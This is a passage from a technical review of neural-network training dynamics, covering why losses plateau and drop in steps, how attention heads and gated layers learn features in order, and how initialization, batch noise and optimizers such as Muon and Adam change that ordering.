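dρ/dt = κρ^(κ−1)U

Here κ is the number of weights multiplied together in the neuron's output near zero. It is 2 for a linear neuron and 3 for one that squares its input. The wait therefore depends on ε in the same way as the escape time of a κ-layer linear network. For linear networks, the highest available utility is half the largest remaining singular value, so larger singular values are again learned first.

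#### Parity, step by step

The rule also works when there are no singular values to rank. In two-bit parity with squaring neurons, the utility has two kinds of maximum that are equally high, one along (1, 1) with a positive output weight and one along (1, −1) with a negative output weight. The data favor neither direction, so the starting weights determine which neuron becomes active first.

Suppose the first neuron's weight vector lies along (1, 1). Its output settles at ¼(x₁ + x₂)², which is correct when the inputs agree and 0 when they differ, so the loss falls from 2 to 1. The remaining error then makes a second neuron grow along (1, −1). This neuron adds −¼(x₁ − x₂)², which brings the loss to 0. The rule therefore predicts up to two plateaus, at losses of 2 and 1, on a task where the linear theory predicts no learning.

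#### Adding on a clock

Kunin and colleagues' main nonlinear example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. They represent each number by rotating a fixed pattern that many places. Given the patterns for two numbers, the network has to output the pattern for their sum. The fixed pattern is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the network learns the strongest wave first. In a simulation with 18 neurons that square their input and three waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, the network learned the waves in that order.

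Learning time depends more steeply on strength for waves than for modes. The highest utility for a wave is proportional to the cube of its strength, so halving the strength makes its dormant neurons grow eight times more slowly. In a two-layer linear network, halving a mode's strength only roughly doubles the time before it is learned.

Chance matters more when the frequencies are equally strong. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) represented each number as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which contains every frequency in equal measure. All the frequencies then competed within each neuron, and the one with the best combination of starting size and alignment won. In a network of 512 ReLU neurons, every neuron ended up with one frequency, and together they covered all 11. Two runs on the same data can therefore assign the same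 features to different neurons.

*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) applies the same two-step description to a wider family of algebraic tasks. But the framework is limited to two-layer networks, and Kunin and colleagues have proved only for diagonal linear networks that it matches gradient flow as the starting weights shrink to zero. For fully connected linear networks, the match is a conjecture supported by simulations. Their definitions allow tanh, but none of their worked examples uses it, so the doubts about tanh networks remain. The rule can also be hard to use because it requires working out the utility for each new combination of activation and data.

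### What this could mean for gated feed-forward layers

Many current language models no longer use the plain feed-forward layer of the original transformer. Each unit in their feed-forward layers computes two linear functions of its input, passes one through an activation such as SiLU, and multiplies the results:

v · SiLU(g·x) · (u·x)

Here g and u are input weights and v is the output weight. None of the papers discussed here analyses units of this kind, so the rest is inference from their results.

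Near zero, SiLU(z) is about z/2, so the unit computes roughly ½v(g·x)(u·x). This is quadratic in the input weights, and κ is 3. If the weights started small enough, such units should grow one at a time, beginning with the one that has a head start. Their escape time should grow as 1/ε, compared with ln(1/ε) for an ordinary two-layer block with GELU. Adding units should shorten the plateaus, as it does in other quadratic networks.

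Gated units should also respond to different patterns than linear networks do. For two-bit parity, the average of y(g·x)(u·x) is g₁u₂ + g₂u₁, so the unit can detect the product x₁x₂ from the start. If the target is x₁ and the inputs are symmetric around zero, the average is zero, so the unit would at first fail to detect the kind of signal that a linear network learns.

Two features of a real transformer would soften this contrast. Its skip connections can pass on a linear signal without gated units. And if all the inputs share a constant component, one of a gated unit's two factors is nearly constant, so the unit is almost linear. Researchers could measure how much of the difference remains by training small transformers, some with gated feed-forward layers and some with ordinary ones, from the same small starting weights. They could then check whether extra units shorten the plateaus only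 in the gated models.

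## Does the account extend to attention?

An attention head multiplies its query, key and value weights together. Such products delay learning in both linear networks and attention. It is less clear whether singular values still determine what an attention layer learns first, and when.

### Regression from examples

The best-understood case is linear attention, which leaves out the softmax function. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, trained it on in-context linear regression. Each sequence contains N examples that pair an input x with the output w·x, where w is a hidden vector. The sequence ends with a new input x_q, and the model has to predict w·x_q. If w = (2, −1), the context might pair (1, 1) with 1 and (3, 1) with 5, and the right answer for (0, 1) is −1. Memorising one w doesn't help, because w changes from one sequence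 to the next.

With suitable starting weights, the prediction depends on the examples only through the vector

β = (1/N) Σ y_n x_n

which averages each input multiplied by its output. In a long context, β is close to Λw, where Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The right answer is then β·(Λ⁻¹x_q), so the model has to learn Λ⁻¹.

Theorists often merge the query and key matrices of each head into one matrix U. The prediction is then

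Σ v_i βᵀU_i x_q

where v_i is the value weight of head i. Only two sets of weights multiply each other here. If we treat every product of an entry of β and an entry of x_q as an input, this is exactly a two-layer linear network with one output. Such a network has only one mode, so the loss has one plateau and one drop. The escape time grows as ln(1/ε), where ε is the size of the starting weights, and when the inputs are white the model's output follows the familiar S-shaped curve.

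Practical transformers keep the query and key matrices separate. In the simplest version, each head has one query vector q_i and one key vector k_i, and the prediction becomes

Σ v_i (β·k_i)(q_i·x_q)

Now three weights multiply each other, and the loss falls in several steps. At each step, one head aligns with a principal component, one of the perpendicular directions along which the inputs vary. For a component with variance λ and a long context, Zhang and colleagues reduce the growth of a head to

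τ dv/dt = λ²v²(1 − λv³)

Near zero this is the quadratic growth described earlier, so the escape time is about τ/(λ²v(0)). Within one head, all components share the same v, and the weights along each component grow at a relative rate of λ²v, so the component with the largest variance outgrows the others. The data determine which component the model learns first, but the head that learns it depends on the random starting weights.

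In one simulation, the inputs had four components with variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For long contexts, the theory gives:

| Variance of the component | Loss before the model learns it | Loss afterwards | Relative time to learn it (1/λ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 16 |

Training could come to rest at any of 16 functions, one for each subset of the four components. When it starts from small weights, it visits only five of them. For the 32-example contexts used in the simulation, the formula predicts a final loss of about 0.13 instead of 0, because the model relies on the covariance of the whole training data rather than that of each context. The losses at the plateaus in six runs matched the predictions well.

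Each plateau corresponds to a recognisable algorithm. After m drops, the model performs principal component regression. It keeps only the part of x_q along the first m components and applies the hidden rule to that part. After the last drop, it performs approximately ordinary least-squares regression. The merged version ends up with the same algorithm after one drop instead of four, so the number of drops cannot be inferred from the finished models alone.

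In practice, heads have more than one query-key pair, which removes some of the plateaus. All the pairs in a head share its value weight, so once the first pair has made that weight grow, the others escape quickly. With eight components, the loss had eight plateaus when each head had one pair, four clear plateaus with two pairs, and two with four pairs. The steps also depend on the optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that in the same model, an idealised version of Muon makes all the heads learn at the same time.

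Linear attention therefore learns components in the order the linear theory predicts, with larger-variance components first, but the timing differs. The wait before each component is learned grows as 1/ε, and halving the component's variance quadruples the wait.

### Ranks that grow one at a time

An earlier attempt kept the softmax and simplified the weights instead. Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, assumed that every attention matrix is diagonal. Each entry of the product of the query and key matrices is then one number times another, and the same holds for the value matrix and the output matrix that follows it. Such a pair, u and v, obeys

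du/dt = gv
dv/dt = gu

where g is the rate at which the loss would fall if the product uv increased. In the a-times-b problem, g is s − ab. In a transformer it depends on all the other weights, but it barely changes while training lingers near a saddle, so the pair grows exponentially there.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that when the weights start at a tiny size α, training proceeds in stages, each lasting a time proportional to log(1/α). At the end of each stage, the rank of one of these matrix products rises by at most one. The theorem allows any number of layers and heads, but only the attention weights are trained. It also assumes that no two pairs start growing rapidly at the same moment, and that each resting point is a strict minimum for the weights already in use. They checked assumptions like these numerically on a single attention head. Cross-entropy, the loss that language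 models use, can violate the strict-minimum assumption because the weights may keep growing forever.

In this theorem, g takes new values at every saddle, so no fixed list of singular values determines the order of learning. The equations do imply that a head can't learn its attention pattern before its value and output weights. While those weights are zero, the pattern has no effect on the loss, so g is zero for the query and key weights.

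Boix-Adserà and colleagues then dropped the simplifications and trained ordinary vision transformers, and GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, with a practical optimizer and cross-entropy loss. They measured the stable rank of the change in each matrix product since the start of training. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so singular values of 4, 2 and 1 give 21/16, or about 1.3. The stable rank of the change rose gradually during training and stayed low compared with that of the starting weights. In a vision transformer, smaller starting weights made the effect stronger.

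A gradual rise in rank is consistent with the theorem but doesn't confirm its stages. The rise could come from many overlapping steps, or from updates that slowly accumulate in new directions without any saddle. The measurements also don't show whether the directions appeared in an order predictable from the data.

### Why the attention pattern waits

When training starts with tiny query and key weights, a linear attention head outputs almost nothing, but a softmax head averages all the tokens it can attend to. Later layers can learn from that average immediately, so part of the model can improve while the attention pattern stays the same.

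Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, analyse a very small example. The model reads a string of symbols from an alphabet of d and has to decide whether it contains one particular symbol, which it isn't told. It has an attention score α_i and an output weight β_i for each symbol. If γ_i is the share of attention that symbol i receives, the output is

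f = Σ β_i γ_i − 1

Differentiating the softmax shows how the output responds to a change in an attention score:

∂f/∂α_i = γ_i (β_i − Σ β_j γ_j)

The bracket is the difference between one symbol's output weight and the average. If all the output weights are equal, every bracket is zero, and moving attention from one symbol to another changes nothing. The output weights can still learn under equal attention, because the target symbol occurs only in positive strings. The attention gets a signal only after the target symbol's weight has grown larger than the others.

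Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that the order matters. One gradient step on the output weights, one large step on the attention scores and further training of the output weights solve the task to any desired accuracy. Training only one of the two sets of weights fails for some target symbols, and so does taking the attention step first. With 50 symbols, the test accuracies were:

| Training plan | Test accuracy |
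|---|---|
| Both together | 1.00 |
| Attention only | 0.50 |
| Output only | 0.86 |
| One attention step, then output | 0.76 |
| One output step, one attention step, then output | 1.00 |

The theorem covers only training in separate phases. In experiments where both sets trained together, attention also lagged to some degree on all six tasks. The three-phase plan matched joint training on five of them. On the sixth, which required two symbols to be present and used a model with four heads, the plan reached 0.93 and joint training reached 0.99. Training the attention alone did as well as the plan on that task. A likely reason is that with several heads and random output weights, some head already favours a target symbol by chance. Large models have many heads, so they may depend less on this order.

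*Focus and Dilution* finds the same delay in a one-layer transformer trained with cross-entropy. Each token in its data either repeats the previous one or is drawn at random from fixed frequencies. When the model attends equally to all tokens, the average of any long context is close to those frequencies. The correlation matrix at the output layer therefore has a single mode, and the model learns the overall token frequencies and stalls near a saddle. A linear network that received the current token directly would have as many modes as there are tokens, but here the averaging hides all but one of them until the attention becomes selective.

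In a transformer, the correlations that later layers can learn from depend on the attention pattern, which is still changing during training. This is a basic obstacle to using singular values there.

In this model, the query and key weights grow exponentially once training is near the saddle, and attention first shifts towards the most common token, regardless of the current token. It later moves away as the model learns to tell tokens apart, and the cycle repeats for the next most common token. The proof covers the neighbourhood of each saddle separately. The path between saddles, and similar shifts of attention on Wikipedia text and children's stories, were observed with the same one-layer design but not proved.

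### Sparse patterns, one after another

The order of learning can depend on importance as well as frequency. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) generated sequences in which each token depends on the previous 12, divided into three groups of four positions. Each group influences the next token through its own matrix. The matrices differ in magnitude, so some groups matter more than others.

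A one-block transformer with three heads started with equal attention everywhere. By step 60, all three heads concentrated on the most important group. By step 300, one of them had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group. During training, the model's predictions came close to those of a model that can attend only four tokens back, and then to those of one that can attend eight tokens back. This suggests that the model learns where to attend and how to use the information simultaneously, one group at a time.

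The importance of a group is not a singular value of the input-output correlation matrix. Suppose the target depends on two earlier tokens, x₁ and x₂, each a vector of two uncorrelated numbers with variance 1:

y = 2x₁ + Rx₂

where R rotates a vector by 90 degrees. The rows of the correlation matrix are (2, 0, 0, −1) and (0, 2, 1, 0). They are at right angles and equally long, so both singular values are √5. A deep linear network would see two equally strong modes and learn everything in one drop. The theory of Yüksel and colleagues ranks positions by the size of their matrices instead, so an attention model should learn to use x₁ first and x₂ later.

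Their theorems cover a simplified regression task, in which each group is a single position and the softmax depends only on position. They prove the following parts of the path:

- Identical heads that already lean towards the most important position all converge to it.
- Nearly identical heads follow the same path for a time that grows as log(1/ε), where ε is now the difference between them at the start.
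- A head that then starts to lean towards the second position goes on to learn it, provided that the other heads adapt much faster than it does.

Nobody has combined these parts into a proof of the whole sequence starting from random weights, and the link to the transformer with 12 positions is based on resemblance.

When Yüksel and colleagues made all three groups equally important, the model learned one pattern first and then the other two together. When the heads started exactly equal, it learned only one pattern. In the 16-bit task described earlier, where every output bit is equally hard, Baherwani and colleagues found that the order in which a softmax transformer learns the bits changes with the random seed. So the data can determine the order when the patterns differ enough in importance, but otherwise the order depends on chance.

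Softmax attention heads sometimes learn much as the linear theory predicts. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a model that has to return the one token carrying a signal in a sequence where the rest are noise. The signal is a mix of a few hidden directions, and each head has one trainable vector. The heads first move together towards the average signal, then stall, and then separate as they learn further directions, with the subtler ones learned later.

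This stall comes from symmetry in the data. It can't come from multiplied weights, because each head has only one set. A direction whose sign flips at random between sequences pulls a head equally both ways until the head leans to one side. Random vectors in D dimensions overlap by about 1/√D, so the lean starts tiny, then grows exponentially. Sagitova and colleagues prove that separation begins after a time proportional to log D, if the average signal and the starting weights are small. The earlier *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) reduces softmax training to equations for the spectra of the weights and uses them to describe how heads develop on several regression tasks at once.

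Apart from the theorem with diagonal matrices, all these softmax results concern a single attention layer, and none covers several layers with unrestricted weights. Softmax can also change the kind of transition. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) uses a Bayesian analysis that varies the amount of data, and finds that linear attention comes to copy gradually, whereas softmax attention does so abruptly.

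### Inside a plateau

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) examines what a transformer computes while its loss is flat. The main task is the moving-window sum, in which the model reads 16 numbers between 1 and 16 and then writes 16 more. The first output repeats the first input, and every later output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs, minus 17 if the sum is 17 or more. For the inputs 5, 9, 14, 3, the outputs are 5, 14, 6, 0.

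The model has one layer with a single head of linear attention, followed by an ordinary feed-forward part. Gopalani and Hu left out the softmax because earlier work had attributed plateaus to softmax weakening the gradient. They used a practical optimizer and new examples at every step, so the model couldn't memorise its training data. The loss still stalled and then dropped suddenly, and the plateau was longer with softmax.

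During the plateau, the model already copied the first number correctly, which was the easy part of the task. Models also found partial solutions to other tasks. A model learning to add multi-digit numbers got the final carry right first, and one learning to rearrange a sequence produced the right tokens in the wrong order.

Apart from the first output, the model mostly repeated itself, and within about 50 steps roughly 80% of its outputs were the same as the next one. The vectors inside the model had also become nearly parallel after the attention layer, though not before it. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles, rose to about 0.95. A head that attends to the wrong places produces similar mixtures at every position, so the later layers can't distinguish the positions.

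Repetition in the training data doesn't explain this. In a task with running totals, consecutive correct outputs are never equal, but the model still used only a few different tokens during the plateau, and the similarity reached 0.8. When the correct output was the first number repeated 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau.

#### Progress before the drop

Gopalani and Hu measured what share of the attention fell on the inputs that each output needs. This share rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, more gradually than the loss fell. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss hardly moved while the share increased noticeably and the repetition declined, much as modes in a linear network grow while the loss is still nearly flat.

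To test whether attention controls the length of the plateau, they changed it during training:

- Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start made the model learn faster, and the similarity peaked at only about 0.6.
- Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau longer, and the outputs stayed repetitive throughout.
- Giving a new model the final attention weights and embeddings of a trained one, and training only the remaining layers, removed any significant plateau.
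- Giving it the final feed-forward weights, or the final embeddings and output layer, left the plateau in place.

A product of weights would produce the first three results. In the a-times-b problem, multiplying the output by c makes small weights grow c times as fast, and fixing a at its final value removes the plateau. But fixing b would also remove it, whereas in the transformer, fixing the feed-forward part did not. One possible reason is that linear attention is itself a product of four weight matrices, which still have to develop together even when the feed-forward part is already trained. Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention takes so long to learn, and their experiments don't establish that the plateau is a saddle point.

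#### Pythia and OLMo

They looked for the same symptoms in language models. They gave 100 science questions to early checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and had them generate eight tokens for each question. At the start of training, the similarity between the vectors for these tokens was between 0.4 and 0.65. Within a few steps it rose above 0.9, and many answers consisted of one repeated token, such as a line break. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, and had fallen to about 0.43 by step 600.

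Nearly parallel vectors therefore aren't limited to small models. But a language model's average loss falls steeply during this early phase, so parallel vectors don't imply a plateau in the loss. They may arise only because the model has learned the overall token frequencies and little else, and so makes nearly the same prediction at every position. Gopalani and Hu did not change the attention in these larger models. The closest evidence for larger models comes from the patching of Pythia's attention patterns described earlier.

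## Do the theory's assumptions hold in the training of large models?

Most of the results so far describe gradient flow on squared error, starting from small weights, but nobody trains a large language model this way. Some of the differences should remove the steps, while others should only blur or delay them.

### Starting weights

Whether a linear network trains in the lazy or the rich regime depends on the balance between its layers as well as on the overall size of its weights. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the two-layer network exactly for layers of unequal size. They assume whitened inputs and a hidden layer as wide as the input or the output, whichever is smaller. The starting weights must also satisfy

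W_2ᵀW_2 − W_1W_1ᵀ = λI

where I is the identity matrix and λ measures how much larger the second layer is than the first. Gradient flow keeps λ constant.

For a single mode, the condition says that b² − a² = λ. It follows that a² + b² = √(λ² + 4u²), so the learned strength u = ab obeys

τ du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²) (s − u)

With λ = 0, this is the logistic equation, which gives plateaus and S-shaped rises. When λ is much larger than 2s, the square root is almost constant and

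u(t) ≈ s(1 − e^(−|λ|t/τ))

As in the earlier example with a = 3 and b = 0, there is no initial plateau, and all the modes now rise at the same rate. In the copying task with strengths 4, 2 and 1, all three modes reach half strength within about 0.07 time units when λ = 10. In the balanced network, they took 1.9, 3.6 and 6.9 time units, respectively.

A slight imbalance λ shortens the plateau but doesn't remove it. When λ is small, a mode that starts at zero strength reaches half strength at the same time as a balanced mode that starts at strength λ/4.

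Dominé and colleagues show that very wide networks approximately satisfy this condition under LeCun initialization, a common scheme that sets the variance of each weight to 1 divided by the number of inputs to its layer. When the hidden layers have equal width, this initialization is the boundary case γ = 1 in the analysis by Jacot and colleagues. In that case, widening the network neither removed nor lengthened the plateaus.

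In a linear network with equally many inputs and outputs, which layer has the larger weights doesn't affect whether training is lazy or rich. In networks that narrow or widen, an imbalance in one direction makes training lazy, while an imbalance in the other makes it start lazy and turn rich after a delay that depends on λ. Dominé and colleagues note that in networks with nonlinear units, much larger weights in the second layer speed up rich training instead of preventing it.

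Engineers also use rules that adjust the starting variance and each layer's learning rate to the width, so that activations and gradients behave consistently as a network grows. These rules can keep training rich at any width, but rich training doesn't guarantee steps, as the earlier test with large low-rank weights showed.

None of the studies discussed here varied a language model's initialization scale and measured when its abilities appeared. The closest evidence is from Boix-Adserà and colleagues' vision transformer, in which smaller starting weights made the gradual rise in rank more pronounced. The theory predicts that dividing all the starting weights by ten would add a fixed 2.3τ/s to the wait for a skill that depends on two small factors, and would make the wait ten times as long for a skill that depends on three.

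### Noise from small batches

Practical training estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step, which makes the steps partly random. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, calculated how this noise affects each mode when the layers are balanced and aligned. The variance of the random change in a mode is proportional to

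(η/B) L² (s − u)² u^(4 − 4/L)

where η is the learning rate, B the batch size and L the number of layers. This is zero when the mode hasn't started to grow and zero again when the network has fully learned it. With two layers, the noise peaks when the mode is half learned, and with four layers at 60% of its target. Noise therefore does little to push a network off a plateau, because it is weakest exactly where the network is stuck.

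In simulations with noisy gradient steps, a six-layer network with five modes still learned the modes one at a time, from strongest to weakest, but each took longer than with the full gradient. This is possibly because each noisy step near a saddle multiplies the size of a mode by a random factor. A gain of 50% followed by a loss of 50% leaves only 75% of the original size.

The timing is less well understood than the order. In one comparison, the continuous equations that Corlouer and colleagues used predicted that learning all the modes would take about 30 units of time, but actual training with small batches took about 200. Training also differs from the equations when the targets contain random errors, because the modes then keep fluctuating around their final values.

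If gradient noise slows the escape from a plateau, models should escape in fewer steps when trained with larger batches, which reduce that noise. Induction heads do form in fewer steps with larger batches, but this would also happen if a model needed to see a certain amount of text before forming them.

### An optimizer that levels the modes

Changing the optimizer can violate the theory's assumptions more severely. Muon, an optimizer for weight matrices, averages the gradient over recent steps, takes the singular value decomposition of the result, and sets all the nonzero singular values to 1. This preserves the singular directions but discards their relative sizes.

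The two-example task described earlier has an input-output correlation matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and modes of strength 3 and 1. If both weight matrices start as 0.01 times the identity matrix, the direction of steepest descent for the first layer is very nearly the matrix with rows (0.02, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.02), which has singular values 0.03 and 0.01. Gradient descent multiplies this matrix by the learning rate, here 0.01, and adds the result to the weights.

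Muon first replaces both singular values, 0.03 and 0.01, with 1. The strong mode contributes 0.5 to every entry, and the weak mode contributes 0.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere. The sum is the identity matrix, which does not show which mode is stronger.

| | Gradient descent | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| First change in the strong mode's weight | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| First change in the weak mode's weight | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
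| Steps until the strong mode is half learned | about 170 | about 120 |
| Steps until the weak mode is half learned | about 460 | about 70 |

Under Muon, both weights grow linearly, so after k steps each mode has a strength of about (ηk)². The weak mode finishes first because its weight only has to reach 1, while the strong mode's has to reach √3. In general, the time to learn a mode is proportional to √s. The loss still falls slowly for the first few steps, but smaller starting weights don't prolong this slow start, and the network never comes near the saddle where it has learned only the strong mode.

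*Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) reports the same behaviour from random starting weights, which line up with the modes early in training. The evidence is calculations and simulations, not a full proof. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) shows something similar for a model that outputs probabilities. On a task of recalling associations, all blocks of the weight matrix grow together and then oscillate around their best values.

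In linear attention, replacing gradient descent with Muon affects the heads. *To Use or not to Use Muon* calculates that, with an idealised version of Muon, the time to learn a component scales as the inverse cube root of its variance. Halving the variance therefore increases the time by about 26%, whereas with gradient descent it quadruples the time.

The same paper tests what a network loses when it stops learning simple things first:

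- An image classifier saw handwritten digits with an extra bright pixel whose position also gave away the answer. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the network relied on the digit alone for longer, while with Muon it began to use the pixel earlier. When the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger feature, Muon gave the better results on digits without it.
- A linear network had to pass information from seven input formats to seven output formats through a shared layer, and saw only 14 of the 49 combinations. Gradient descent found the common rule and handled the other combinations too. Idealised Muon fitted the training combinations equally well but failed on the rest.
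- A two-layer softmax transformer learned to count around a ring of eight numbers in steps of different sizes. With gradient descent it could also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen. With Muon it did poorly on them.

These tasks were designed to reward a shared solution, and the first shows that the advantage can go either way. The image classifier is the most useful case for understanding plateaus. It was nonlinear and trained with cross-entropy loss and small batches, but its reliance on the two features still followed curves that resembled the growth of two modes under each optimizer.

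### Adam, and how noise changes Muon

Adam, long the default optimizer for neural networks, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Theorists often replace it with sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, up or down.

In the two-example task, all four entries of the descent direction are positive, so sign descent adds the same number to each. A matrix with equal entries contains only the strong mode, so the weak mode does not grow until the strong one is almost complete. If the steps are small enough, the weak mode then grows without a plateau. If each mode had its own input and output, sign descent would increase both equally, as Muon does. The order of learning under sign descent therefore depends on how the modes align with individual weights.

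*Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) analyses diagonal linear networks, in which each mode has its own weights. Near zero, a mode of strength u in a network with L layers grows at a rate proportional to u^(2 − 2/L) under gradient flow and u^(1 − 1/L) under sign descent. Because the exponent for sign descent is below 1, the escape time stays bounded however small the starting weights are. In the paper's experiments, Adam escaped from saddles where stochastic gradient descent with a small learning rate stayed stuck.

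The linear theory attributes plateaus to slow escape from a saddle point where the weights are close to zero. Adam-like optimizers should escape such a saddle quickly, yet language models trained with them still acquire abilities abruptly, which the theory does not easily explain. Either the plateaus have another cause, or something in real training makes the escape slow again.

Noise is one possible reason that updates based only on the gradient's sign could still depend on its size. If the true gradient is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the measured sign is positive 54% of the time, so the average sign is 0.08. If the true gradient is 0.2, the average sign is 0.16. With enough noise, the average update is again proportional to the gradient, so stronger modes move faster.

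Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, show that this happens to Muon. For a two-layer linear network with strong noise, their averaged equation is

du/dt = √u (s − u)

A mode of strength s that starts near zero reaches half its target at time 1.76/√s. Stronger modes are still learned first, but a mode of strength 4 is learned only twice as fast as one of strength 1. The long plateau doesn't return, because √u is much larger than u when u is tiny. Adding layers brings the equation closer to the logistic one. In simulations of low-rank matrix reconstruction, small batches produced clearer delays than the equation predicts, perhaps because real batch noise has more structure than the noise in the theory.

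Evidence from larger models is indirect because it measures effective rank, not the order in which the models learned things. In a vision transformer, the effective rank of the combined query and key weights was about 42% higher with the largest batches than with the smallest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size at a fixed learning rate raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%.

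Practical versions of Muon also equalize singular values only approximately, by applying a polynomial for a few rounds. *Finite Spectral Depth Controls Gaussian Entrance Rank* (Long, 2026) studies a cubic version in which each round multiplies a tiny singular value by about 1.5, so four rounds raise a value of 0.001 to only about 0.005. Long proves for a simplified quadratic network that enough rounds let training bypass the first saddle that gradient flow would approach, provided the task meets an extra condition. In one constructed example, this took at least four rounds.

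### Comparing Muon and Adam on abrupt transitions

According to NVIDIA, the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-5 were trained with Muon, and *To Use or not to Use Muon* reports the same of DeepSeek-V4. Researchers can therefore ask whether an optimizer that skips saddles in theory also removes abrupt transitions in practice.

The closest comparisons concern grokking on small arithmetic tasks. *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (2025) reports that networks generalize sooner with Muon than with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (2026) attributes the speedup to the levelling of singular values rather than to the way Muon scales its updates. It also notes that the ranking of optimizers can flip depending on whether one records the first time a network passes the accuracy threshold or requires it to stay above the threshold.

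The warning is relevant to *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026). Over five seeds, the median network grokked after 5,400 steps with Muon and 8,300 with AdamW. Grokking times differed by at most 100 steps across the Muon runs and by up to 7,700 across the AdamW runs. But every Muon setting in the search later lost test accuracy, so the comparison is between the fastest unstable Muon setting and the fastest stable AdamW setting.

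In any case, grokking concerns unseen data, so a shorter delay doesn't show that Muon shortens plateaus in the training loss.

A decisive test would be to pretrain a small language model twice, once with Muon and once with Adam, from the same starting weights and on the same text in the same order. Researchers could then record when the induction bump and a set of individual abilities appear in each run. There doesn't seem to be a published comparison of this kind.

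Training the same model with Adam and with Muon would help test whether the plateaus come from small weights that multiply one another. If they do, Muon should shorten them, especially for the weakest patterns. If a plateau lasts for the same number of tokens with both optimizers, its length more likely reflects how much text the model has to see. The test should include large batches, because noise from small batches can make Muon learn the strongest patterns first, as gradient descent does. A third run with plain gradient descent would be the best baseline, since Adam also escapes saddles faster than the theory assumes, but large models are often unstable when trained with plain gradient descent.

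### Loss, inputs and step size

Cross-entropy leaves the start of a step intact and stretches its end. Take a single output u = ab that should be as large as possible, with the two-class version of the loss, ln(1 + e^(−u)). If the two weights are equal,

τ du/dt = 2u / (1 + e^u)

While u is tiny, it grows exponentially, and the plateau lengthens with ln(1/u₀) as before. Once u is large, its growth slows but never stops, and the loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/t instead of exponentially. The loss can therefore still be falling from one step when the next begins. The theorem by Jacot and colleagues still covers the first escape, but not the order of the later modes.

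The lack of a finite minimum can even reverse the order in which features are learned under some optimizers. Sharpness-aware minimization computes the gradient a short distance uphill from the current weights, then applies it at the original point. *Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) studied this method in two-layer diagonal linear networks with this loss. With one version of the method, the network relied on weak features first and strong ones later. With another, weights that started smaller than the uphill move shrank to zero, so the network never learned the corresponding features.

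Correlated inputs are a less serious problem for the theory. Corlouer and colleagues expect their results, like the exact solution, to extend to inputs with unequal variances along the modes. For other inputs, the late change of direction described earlier can blur the steps. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) still found abrupt drops in linear attention with correlated inputs, under both gradient descent and sharpness-aware minimization, which spaced the drops more evenly. Its authors consider sharpness-aware minimization too computationally demanding for even medium-sized language models, so the method has little bearing on how large models train.

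The theory also assumes tiny steps. Gradient descent diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature of the loss. Near the solution of a two-layer linear network, that curvature is 2s, where s is the strength of the strongest mode, so the limit is 1/s. With modes of strength 4 and 1, the learning rate must stay below 0.25 however slowly the weak mode grows. Larger steps within that limit can shorten a plateau but can't remove it. Muon has no such limit because its steps have a fixed size. Rhee and colleagues show that Muon oscillates around the solution until the learning rate falls.

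### Normalization and residual connections

Normalization layers rescale each vector to a standard size. If a weight matrix feeds directly into one, halving the matrix leaves the output unchanged and doubles the gradient, so small weights in that position don't cause a plateau. But in many current transformers, normalization comes before each attention or feed-forward part. The weights inside the part still multiply one another, and its output is still zero when they are all zero, so the saddle remains. This is only an algebraic argument, and none of the studies discussed here measured plateaus with and without normalization.

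With residual connections (the skip connections described earlier), a stack of parts with two weights each computes, for one mode,

(1 + a₁b₁)(1 + a₂b₂)(1 + a₃b₃) ⋯

With skip connections, the product is (1 + a₁b₁)(1 + a₂b₂)(1 + a₃b₃) ⋯, which is about 1 + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + ⋯ while the weights are small. Each pair grows as it would in a two-layer network, so the escape time depends on ln(1/ε) however many parts there are. Without skip connections, the escape time for six layers would grow as 1/ε⁴. If each part were a single weight, the product would be (1 + w₁)(1 + w₂) ⋯, whose gradient at zero is not zero, so there would be no plateau. The skip-connection simulations by Zhang, Saxe and Latham are consistent with this analysis. Attention parts multiply more weights together and can still take longer to escape.

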